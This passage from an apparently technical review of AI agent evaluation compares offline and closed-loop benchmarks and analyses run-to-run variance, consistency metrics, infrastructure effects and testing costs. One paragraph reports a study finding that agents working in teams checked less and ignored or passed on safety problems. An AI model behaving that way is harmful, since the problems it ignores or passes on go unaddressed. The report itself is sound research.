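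Real agents tend to choose the obvious action, so the loss is smaller in practice. Im and colleagues found that scoring against a single route underestimated agents by up to 16.09 percentage points, half of the agent's score in that case. Accepting all the marked actions brought agreement with human judges to 94.72%. But an agent that takes a valid alternative still doesn't see the result of its choice, because the test records the default action in its history and shows it the next default screen.

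Penalizing agents for routes that differ from the recording can also change their ranking. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) scored the same agents on recorded web tasks and on live websites, where a person watched each run and judged the result. Only tasks that had gone out of date were rewritten. Success on whole tasks was substantially higher on the live sites. GPT-4 predicted individual recorded steps much less accurately than the smaller model FLAN-T5-XL, yet completed 4.4 percentage points more of the live tasks, probably because FLAN-T5-XL had been trained on similar recordings and copied their routes more closely.

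Sager and colleagues cite another agent whose success rate was 12% offline and 36% online, and they call the offline rate a lower bound on the true one. This is correct if the offline score requires every step to match and the website is deterministic and hasn't changed, because an agent that matches every recorded step will then succeed on the real site. It isn't correct if the score is the share of matching steps, which can be too low because valid alternatives count as errors, or too high because errors don't compound offline.

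In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated recorded routes. Offline tests on the old pages still give repeatable scores, but many of those scores are for websites that have since changed.

Xue and colleagues built a new benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites and had people grade six agents. Four of the agents succeeded on 28% to 31% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56%, and OpenAI's Operator on 61%. The study mainly contrasts these results with WebVoyager, which also uses live sites and where reported success rates for some agents were nearly 90%, although people sometimes cite it as evidence about offline testing. The two benchmarks differ mainly in their tasks. In samples from each, an agent that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of the WebVoyager tasks and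 22% of the new ones, so a test can be online and closed-loop and still be much too easy.

In the study, Operator went back to check the task's requirements and corrected its own filters, using 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. Offline tests can't reward this behaviour, and a test that accepts one recorded action per step would count most of the extra work as mistakes.

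The measure often changes between the two settings as well. *WebCanvas* (2024) compared an agent called MindAct offline and online, but scored it on correct actions offline and on intermediate states of the website online. A gap between two such scores can't be attributed to the setting alone.

### Approximating a closed loop cheaply

Several groups have tried to get some of the benefits of a closed loop without running one. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, prepare extra images in advance. They take a real scene and use 3D reconstruction to render what the cameras would have seen if the car had ended up a little to the left, further along the road or at a different speed. The planner first proposes a four-second path from the real scene, which earns a score $s_1$ and leads to an endpoint $\hat{x}$. It then plans again from each of the prepared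 positions $x^i$, which earns scores $s_2^i$. Positions close to the planner's own endpoint count most:

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat{w}^i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The second stage estimates how well the planner recovers in the states it would probably have reached. Across 83 planners, the combined score correlated at 0.89 with the closed-loop score in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage test. The two-stage test needed 13 planner calls per scene, while the simulator needed 80. The correlation stayed above 0.85 with about three prepared positions per scene instead of twelve.

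Cao and colleagues also checked whether the rendered images themselves caused any loss of performance. A camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and only slightly less, 61.0, on rendered images of the same scenes. Its score fell to 44.2 when the images were rendered from displaced positions. This is one of the cleaner comparisons available because it separates the effect of the agent's position from the effect of rendering.

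Preparing a scene for this method takes one to two hours of computing, although every later planner can use the same images. The planners in the comparison with nuPlan received exact information about the scene rather than camera images. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

For phone agents, an approximation that takes less work is to change the history instead of the scene. An ordinary offline test gives the agent a history of someone else's actions, without the notes and reasoning the agent would have produced. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) puts the agent's own reasoning into the history whenever its action matches the recording, and uses the recorded version when it doesn't. *UI-S1* (2025) also keeps the history the model generated. Its score explained 93% of the variation in results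 on AndroidWorld, an online test with working phone apps, compared with 47% for the offline benchmark AndroidControl-High.

These methods still can't show what happens after a serious mistake, so they should work best when agents have little chance to recover. *OpenCUA* (2025) argues that scores on its offline set of 100 computer tasks should agree with online scores when agents have few steps to spare, and it reports a clear relation between the two under a limit of 15 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent such as Operator would have more room to correct itself, and the relation might well be weaker.

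### Observability

No study covered here isolates observability. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) come closest in *EgoUseBench*. They built local copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps and gave six models matched sets of tasks with the same websites and final goals. In the first setting, the agent received explicit written instructions. In the second, it received a first-person video in advance, as if from the user's smart glasses, and had to work out what "this" referred to. In the third, the video arrived while the agent worked, and the user could change the request.

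Average success was 86.1% with written instructions, 64.2% with the advance video and 63.4% with the live video. In every condition, the agent saw the websites through a screenshot and a structured text description of the page, so only its information about the goal changed. But the agent also had to interpret the video, so the 22-point drop combines failures of observability, where the package of tortillas might be partly out of view, with failures of interpretation, where the agent might misread a clearly visible label.

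The two video settings differ by only 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance with about 200 tasks in each. That difference also understates how difficult changes can be for agents. They did worse when new footage showed that an earlier choice was wrong than when it revealed the target for the first time. Telling them that the scene had changed, or describing it, raised their success.

The form of the observation matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the scaffold. Im and colleagues kept the language model fixed and varied the other four parts of a phone agent: how it turned the screen into text or marked-up images, and the parts that controlled the prompt, history and feedback. Success ranged from 4.72% to 42.72%, but because all four parts varied, the range doesn't isolate the effect of using screenshots instead of text.

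Offline tests may hide the effect of observability altogether. In the study by Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Open got the best offline score without seeing any other cars. If a test's scores don't reveal that an agent lacks traffic information, they can't show how much that information helps.

An experiment that changes what the agent is told at the start would be easy to run on the airline tasks. The tester would include the customer's reservation, her stored cards and the next morning's flights in the first message to the agent in one condition, and have the agent look them up in the other. The database, tools, customer and verifier would stay the same. The prompt would be longer in the first condition, so a third condition with the same amount of irrelevant text would be a useful control.

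### Other agents in the environment

The last two columns of the nuPlan table are an unusually good experiment on the number of agents, because the planner, roads and scoring rule are the same in both. The other cars repeat their recorded movements in one column and respond to the tested car in the other. For the six basic planners, this change moved the score by at most 4 points and reversed the order of only the bottom two. Replayed cars would have been an adequate substitute for responsive ones when choosing among these planners.

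The recorded human drive's score fell much more, from 94 to 80, because the drive is a fixed sequence of movements and can't adapt when the cars around it behave differently from the recording. Reacting agents therefore did little harm except to the plan that couldn't respond to them. This is an interaction between loop type and the number of agents.

The simple behaviour of the other cars limits this result. They follow IDM, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. *Towards learning-based planning* warns that this may favour a planner built on the same formula. In the table by Dauner and colleagues, the IDM planner gained only 1 point when the other cars reacted, so any such advantage was small there. Human drivers, who may brake suddenly or refuse to let a car in, could produce a larger effect.

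For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent is in *τ²-Bench*, which reports that success on the phone-support tasks drops significantly when the agent has to guide the simulated customer instead of fixing the phone itself with both its own tools and the customer's. The faults are the same, but the agent loses direct access to some tools, can no longer see the phone's state, and has to explain each step to somebody who may misunderstand. The drop therefore measures the whole difficulty of working through another person, as the benchmark intends, and not the effect of a second decision-maker alone.

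Comparing different groups of tasks within the benchmark is a poor alternative. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for three models of about 34% to 49% on phone support tasks and 74% to 79% on retail tasks, where the customer has no tools. But the phone tasks took 59.6 steps on average and the retail tasks 26.6, so length alone could account for much of the difference.

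All such results depend on how faithfully the simulated customer behaves. *τ²-Bench* tried to make the customer more reliable by limiting its actions and reports to what its tools and the state of its phone allow. Chen and colleagues went further in *EgoUseBench* and fixed the answer to the agent's question in advance. A fixed answer is cheap and always correct, but the test shows only whether the agent asks, since a badly worded question gets the same reply as a good one.

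The scores on *τ-bench*, *τ²-Bench* and *EgoUseBench* all come from simulated users, whose faults can go unnoticed because they look like failures by the agent. Reading failed runs, as the original *τ-bench* did, can find bad instructions, but it doesn't reveal whether real customers would be less patient, less clear or more forgiving than a language model. Testing this would require people to play the same customers with the same instructions, so that the agents' success rates and ranking could be compared with those from simulated users.

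*Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) varies the number of agents that share an environment. In four simulated settings with shared resources, groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. The version with separate agents is truly multi-agent because each agent's use of a resource affects what remains for the others. But a single agent that serves everyone may also know more about what each user needs, so the comparison could change observability as well as the number of agents.

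### Teams of agents as the system under test

Other studies keep the environment the same and replace the single agent with a team. Their results are about how to build agents and provide little evidence about what a multi-agent environment adds to a test.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks. Every design used GPT-4.1, the same tools and the same scoring, and ran three times on 3,302 tasks. The single agent got 76.65% right. One team design, EvoAgent, got 79.70% with 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent. The other five teams did worse than the single agent, including ChatEval, which got 74.94% with 4.34 times as many tokens.

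Results varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages do not show. ChatEval scored 85% on an instruction-following test, compared with 63% for the single agent, but only 4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 49% for the single agent. In a sample of 371 school mathematics problems, discussion changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6 wrong ones.

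Nine of the ten benchmarks gave the agents no tool except Python, so these are mostly written problems with little environment to explore. The order changed on GAIA, which involves searching for information and reading files. There, a team design called Jarvis solved 46.67% of the tasks and the single agent solved 37.58%. Jarvis also used fewer tokens, though this was a single run.

Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied safety rather than accuracy in *Aligning AI Teams*. On software and consulting tasks, teams could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, since agents in a team checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming a safety lead did. This kind of risk belongs in the description of the system being tested, not in a catalogue of environments, because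 the same tasks may be safe for one agent and less safe for a team.

### When a cheaper environment can stand in

A tester who wants to choose between two agents needs to know how often a cheap test would pick the same one as the expensive test. If both scores are roughly normally distributed across agents and have correlation $\rho$, the chance that they put a random pair in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

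| Cheap test | Expensive test | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering error, front camera (Codevilla and colleagues) | CARLA | 0.39 | 63% |
| Steering error, three cameras (Codevilla and colleagues) | CARLA | 0.77 | 78% |
| AndroidControl-High (*UI-S1*) | AndroidWorld | 0.69 | 74% |
| Test with the model's own history (*UI-S1*) | AndroidWorld | 0.97 | 92% |
| One-stage test on recordings (Cao and colleagues) | nuPlan | 0.83 | 81% |
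| Two-stage test with rendered views (Cao and colleagues) | nuPlan | 0.89 | 85% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Raising the correlation from 0.83 to 0.89 prevents about 4 wrong choices in 100, which is useful but a smaller gain than one might expect from the correlations.

These percentages apply to agents as varied as those in each study. The 83 planners tested by Cao and colleagues ranged from one that kept the car at a constant speed to the best planner available, which made them easy to rank. The candidates that people most want to compare are usually closer together. Suppose a cheap test's score explains 80% of the variation in an expensive test's score. If the candidates' cheap scores are half as spread out, and the unexplained variation is as large as before, the cheap score explains only 50%, and the share of pairs it puts in the right order falls to 75%.

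A test that needs few planner calls is therefore better for screening than for the final choice. With the figures from Cao and colleagues, screening ten planners takes 130 planner calls per scene, and running the best two in the simulator takes another 160. Running all ten in the simulator takes 800. The scenes for the screening test also have to be prepared, but only once.

Offline tests are also more reliable when the candidates are variants of one design. Wang and colleagues cite work by the self-driving company Waymo in which offline error was a good predictor of closed-loop failures within a single family of models, but not across families. A team that retrains the same agent every week can therefore rely on an offline test more than a public leaderboard can. The team should still occasionally run a few versions in the full environment, because a new version may start to recover from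 its mistakes or find routes that the recordings don't contain.

A substitute environment can't answer some questions, however strong the correlation. Recordings can't show whether an agent recovers from its own errors, cars that replay recorded movements can't show whether the agent provokes accidents, and a customer with fixed answers can't show whether the agent explains things clearly.

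## Repeated-run experiments on randomness in agents and environments

When testers repeat a run with the same agent and tasks, the score often changes by a point or more. A difference between two agents or two environments means little unless it is larger than this variation. The variation may come from the agent's language model, the software that runs the model, the environment, the computers or the verifier. Testers need to know the source because each requires a different remedy.

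### Five sources of variation and how to separate them

The most familiar source of randomness is sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but the inference engine (the software that runs the model) can prevent this. Computers round after each addition, so $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ comes to 0.6000000000000001 in ordinary double precision, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ comes to 0.6. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks. *Causal Attribution for Agentic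 Decisions* (2026) describes a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts that shared their first 102 tokens.

When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting loss of throughput at about 61.5%. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that loses less throughput. It generates text the fast way, periodically checks it with fixed-order arithmetic, and goes back if the two disagree. Testers who use another company's model over the internet usually can't choose either method.

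The environment adds randomness through simulated customers, clocks and live websites. The infrastructure adds it through memory limits, slow networks and crashes. The verifier adds it if a language model does the judging or if a software test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. To isolate one source, an experiment has to repeat that part and hold the rest still:

| Source | Hold fixed | Repeat or change |
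|---|---|---|
| Verifier | finished episodes | the scoring |
| Environment | a recorded list of actions | the environment's response to it |
| Inference engine | the prompt, at temperature 0 | the request, with and without fixed-order arithmetic |
| Sampling | the prompt, with fixed-order arithmetic | the random seed of the model |
| Infrastructure | agent, tasks and verifier | memory, processor time, time of day |

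Several groups have run the experiment in the first row. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded 1,929 archived attempts at software repairs without rerunning the agents, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six new verdicts contradicted the archived one, and 7 of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the software containers changed 16 majority verdicts. The same agent came first throughout, but it had solved 100 of 200 tasks to the runner-up's 87, and changes like these could have reversed the order of two closely matched agents.

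Language models grade less consistently. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran two judges three times each on 100 recorded phone episodes. One judge's verdicts changed on 6 episodes and the other's on 4. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, repeating everything three times gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two models, and repeating only the judging gave 0.95 and 0.79. Judging alone can't truly vary more than the whole process that includes it, so the second model's figures mostly show how rough an estimate from three runs is. The two sets of repeats also used somewhat different model settings.

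A single run per task doesn't show how much of the result is due to chance. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* with 30,859 attempts from public leaderboards. Hardly any combination of task, model and scaffold appeared twice, so they couldn't tell a bad run from a task that a particular pairing of model and scaffold always fails.

Repeated runs can also reveal problems that affect many tasks at once. If tasks vary independently, whole-run scores on $N$ fixed tasks should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{V_w/N}$, where $V_w$ is the within-task variance used earlier to calculate standard errors. For 50 airline tasks with $V_w = 0.09$, that is 4.2 points. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, the tester should look for a shared cause, such as a slow server.

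### Ten runs of every task

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest of these measurements in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that people have screened for quality. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

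The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Some of the averages, in percent of tasks solved:

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |

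The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. They are a better guide than the ranges, because a range grows with the number of runs. At temperature 0 the standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and they were no lower than at the usual temperature in any configuration. A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about 24%, so the small increases in the table may be chance, but temperature 0 clearly didn't make the scores stable. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining variation came from the inference engine rather than from timing or tools.

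With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Many papers report improvements of that size from one run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real 2-point improvement with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes 9 runs of each agent, or 9,000 episodes for two agents on 500 tasks. A 1-point improvement needs 36 runs each, or 36,000 episodes.

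A few runs can be enough to rank agents whose scores differ widely. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has agents speed up whole programs, ran eight agents three times. Across runs, an agent's reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its overall score varied by 0.6 to 3.9. The same agents placed first, second and last in every run, while agents with similar scores swapped positions.

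### Early differences between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues also located the first token where two runs of the same task differ. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, at the model's usual temperature the median was the 5th token the model wrote, and at temperature 0 it was the 56th. In both cases, the runs diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B was asked to make a class in the Django web framework iterable. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked only in the file where it expected the class to be, and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

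After the runs diverged at the 94th token, each made thousands of further choices, any of which could have mattered more to the outcome than that token. A tester could find out which steps mattered by copying a run at several points and continuing each copy ten times. If nearly all continuations from step 3 succeed or nearly all fail, the early steps decided the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, though they haven't tested this. The variance of a single task's score can't exceed 0.25, however long the task is.

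### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate of 50% could mean that an agent always solves half the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. Two other measures distinguish these cases. pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If a tester has made $m$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeeded, there are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the attempts. Only failures appear in $\binom{m-c}{k}$ of these sets and only successes in $\binom{c}{k}$, so the estimates for that task are

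$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

The benchmark's figures are averages over all its tasks. Suppose an airline agent tries three tasks five times each and succeeds 5, 3 and 0 times. There are ten ways to pick two of five attempts.

| Successes out of 5 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
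| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **53%** | **63%** | **43%** |

Squaring the average success rate would give 28% for pass^2, which is much too low because the failures are concentrated in one task. The gap between pass@1 and pass^2, here 0.10, is also an estimate of $V_w$, so publishing both figures lets other testers plan how many runs they need.

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five runs) of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 less than 1%. Some tasks are therefore reliably easy for this agent and others nearly hopeless, but it solves more than a third of all tasks in some runs and fails them in others.

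The right measure depends on what happens after a failure. A programmer can ask for five repairs and keep one that passes the tests, so pass@5 is relevant. An airline customer whose booking the agent has wrongly cancelled can't choose among several attempts, so pass^k is the better measure for customer service. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds a practical reason to look at individual tasks: a company can work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks from run to run.

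### Two measures of consistency that disagree

In December 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues proposed that testers report the intraclass correlation coefficient, a statistic from psychology and medicine. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$ICC = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}$$

The coefficient equals 1 if every task gives the same result each time, and 0 if all tasks have the same chance of success and their results differ only by luck. The study used two sets of research questions, GAIA and FRAMES, with 64 attempts at each question in the main experiments. It compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on all 165 GAIA questions. The coefficient was 0.56 to 0.77 on the two easier levels, and on the hardest level it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. On 50 FRAMES questions, it ranged from 0.50 for GPT-5 with search to 0.74 for GPT-4o with search,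 and six other configurations, including Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models, fell in between.

Mustahsan and colleagues read the result on the hardest GAIA questions as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate. Their own figures suggest otherwise. The within-task variance in this table follows from the coefficient and the between-task variance they report:

| Hardest GAIA level | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
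|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| Between-task variance $V_b$ | 0.019 | 0.160 |
| Within-task variance $V_w$ | 0.044 | 0.094 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.30 | 0.63 |

GPT-5's results on a given question varied more than twice as much as GPT-4o's. Its coefficient is still higher because it solves some questions and fails others, whereas GPT-4o fails nearly all of them. The coefficient can be used to compare two agents' consistency only if their accuracy is about the same.

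The study's advice to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the coefficient also rises is therefore too strict. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search scored 13.8 points higher than GPT-4o with search, although its coefficient was lower. Each model made 3,200 attempts, so the standard error of that difference on those 50 questions is about 0.7 points.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because the coefficient needs that many runs to settle. Much of the drift seems to come from their formula, which estimates $V_b$ from the spread of the questions' average scores. With $T$ runs per question, that spread also includes noise of about $V_w/T$. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, this error alone would produce coefficients of 0.64 after two runs and 0.58 after eight, close to the reported 0.65 and 0.59. Subtracting $V_w/T$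 would remove most of the drift. The recommendation applies only to estimating the coefficient, and a tester who just wants to compare two average scores may need fewer or more runs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency without reference to other tasks. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, their score is the average over tasks of

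$$(2\hat p_t - 1)^2 = 1 - 4\hat p_t(1 - \hat p_t)$$

On the Princeton measure, five successes or five failures in five runs give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Applied to the variances in the table, the measure gives about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for GPT-5, whereas the intraclass correlation ranks GPT-5 higher. The two rankings are compatible because the intraclass correlation shows how well one run separates easy tasks from hard ones, while the Princeton measure shows how predictable the result on a given task is.

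Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 to 2026 on GAIA and the 26 sound airline tasks, with five runs per task. They set the temperature to 0 to exclude sampling randomness. Reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults, so comparisons between the two groups mix different sources of randomness. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and an overall reliability score that also covers robustness and calibration improved only slightly over 24 months. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to large models having more ways to solve a task, but a weak model that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score.

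### When extra memory makes a test easier

Infrastructure can shift a score in the same direction on every run, and repeating the runs will not reveal such a shift. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose designers recommend an amount of memory and processor time for each task. Anthropic's system had guaranteed each container that amount and also capped it there, so a container that briefly exceeded it was shut down. The benchmark's official leaderboard uses a more lenient system.

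Anthropic's engineers ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. The path between the two extremes was uneven:

| Limit | Episodes lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | up by about 2 points, within the noise |
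| None | 0.5% | up by 6 points |

Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra room mostly prevented crashes, and most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose faster than crashes fell. Between the last two settings, success rose by nearly 4 points, and avoided crashes could account for at most 1.6 of them. The rest came from tasks that had become easier.

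On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages and use up a small container's memory before writing any solution code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A tight memory limit favours the second approach and a loose one allows both, so the limit affects what the test measures. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, providing five times the usual amount raised scores by only 1.54 points.

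Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount and a separate, higher limit, close enough together that scores at the two don't differ noticeably. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the settings match. Its engineers noticed that scores changed with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on the model's servers, but they haven't measured this.

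### Long tasks in a carefully reset environment

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 106 office tasks in 23 real business applications, such as accounting software and customer databases. The tasks take more than 100 steps on average, and nearly all involve at least two applications. The benchmark fixes the software versions and restores every application to the same starting state before each run. Even so, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised scores by roughly 8 points across four models.

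*SaaS-Bench* calls this pass@3, but it is the average of the best partial scores, where an agent earns credit for each checkpoint it passes. The gain roughly indicates how much each task's score varies between runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 8 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 9.5 points per task. That is close to the variation in *Accelerate Bench*, and averaging over 106 tasks would reduce it to about 0.9 points in the overall score. Since the environment starts from the same state each time, most of the variation probably comes from the model and its inference engine, although the language model that judges some checkpoints may also contribute.

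The best agents completed 3.8% of the tasks in full, though the highest partial score was 43.9%. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this gap to the compounding of errors described earlier. An agent that passes each of $n$ checkpoints with probability $p$ passes all of them with probability $p^n$, so twelve checkpoints at 95% give 54%. The formula assumes that checkpoints are independent, but one failure can cause others. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 registered a client as a person instead of a company, and four later checks on invoices, payments and balances failed as a result. When failures cluster like this, an agent completes more tasks than the formula predicts. For twelve checkpoints at 44% each, the formula predicts about 1 completed task in 19,000.

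### Removing randomness or averaging over it

Testers can respond by making the environment deterministic, with fixed seeds, simulated clocks, recorded tool responses and snapshots of websites. *NetForge RL* (2026), a cyber-defence simulator, derives every random event and even its log timestamps from one seed, so the same actions reproduce an episode exactly, which makes faults much easier to investigate. *ContractBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect expiry times and rate limits, also runs on a simulated clock. Eight tasks accounted for most of the disagreement between its runs, and the other 25 gave almost the same result every time. Because the environment could not have caused the variation, the designers could trace it to agents working close to a deadline, for example when a download link was about to expire.

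Even when an environment can be replayed exactly, results can vary if the agent's model isn't deterministic. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends replaying an unchanged episode several times to measure how much the result varies with no change, and reporting no effect smaller than that.

The score from a deterministic test applies to only one arbitrary version of that test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites an experiment in which changes to prompt formatting that preserved the meaning shifted accuracy by a median of 7.5 points. Those were mostly classification tasks, so the effect on agents may be smaller or larger. A benchmark with a single fixed prompt cannot measure this effect. Rabanser and colleagues similarly object to fixed environments because companies rename fields, change date formats and move databases while their agents are in use.

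Making an agent more deterministic can also change how well it performs. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, so a tester who did this to get more stable results would have measured a much weaker system than the one people use.

A frozen environment may also work only for the solution its designers had in mind. Ding and colleagues examined software tasks where the reference solution needs a new version of a package, which they chose because the problem seemed likely there. They rebuilt an offline grading method that stores only the packages used by the reference solution. It rejected 6 of 15 correct repairs by agents, and all 6 passed once their own packages were available. In a broader sample, switching off the network rejected none of the 59 correct repairs it could have affected, which is still consistent with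 an error rate of up to about 5%. Validating a frozen environment therefore requires testing correct solutions that work differently, as well as the reference solution.

The alternative is to keep the randomness and do more runs. In an example from Jarmak, more runs removed most of an apparent difference between two configurations of a coding agent. One initially led the other by 0.054 on five tasks, mainly because of a lead of 0.300 on one of them. After three runs of each, the overall difference was 0.0035, and the difference on that one task was exactly zero. Three runs cost about three times as much as one, but a tester can save some of this by stopping early. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses a sequential test, which evaluates the evidence after every run and stops once it clearly favours one conclusion.

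Repeating runs doesn't remove the effect of influences that stay the same from run to run, such as Anthropic's memory limits or the choice of scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimated how dependably leaderboards rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates were 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for models across scaffolds. An unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised the model estimates by at most 0.10. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't help either, because only tests with other scaffolds can show which models depend on a particular one.

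Averages are also a poor guide on live websites, which change over time, but for environments that testers control there is a good compromise. They can restore the same software and data before every run but draw several random versions of each task, record the seeds and give the same versions to every agent. Jarmak recommends matching the random conditions in this way, and cites a finding that varying many of them at once and averaging took about 51 times less computing than controlling each source separately. Matching also makes comparisons more precise. If an unlucky version lowers both agents' scores, it has little effect on the difference between them:

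$$\text{Var}(A - B) = V_A + V_B - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs half as many episodes. This works best for random choices made before the episode begins, such as which flights still have seats or the order of search results. It works less well for a simulated customer, whose replies depend on each agent's wording.

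## Records of what agent evaluations cost to run

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) provides the largest public record of what agents cost to test. Its team ran 21,730 episodes with nine models on nine benchmarks for about \$40,000, or \$1.84 per episode. Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so the team ran most configurations only once.

### What one agent costs on each benchmark

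The average cost across models of one pass through a benchmark ranged from \$13 for ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, to more than \$450 for Online Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues' set of 300 tasks on live websites. The evaluators did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about \$20,000.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the bills for seven of the nine benchmarks, including some runs that the team added later:

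| Benchmark | What the agent works with | Tasks | Median cost per task | Median cost per pass | Highest cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | a software project | 50 | \$3.26 | \$163 | \$1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | the code and data of a research paper | 45 | \$1.47 | \$66 | \$510 |
| SciCode | scientific programming problems | 65 | \$1.03 | \$67 | \$625 |
| Online Mind2Web | live websites | 300 | \$0.92 | \$276 | \$1,610 |
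| GAIA | web search and files | 165 | \$0.85 | \$140 | \$2,829 |
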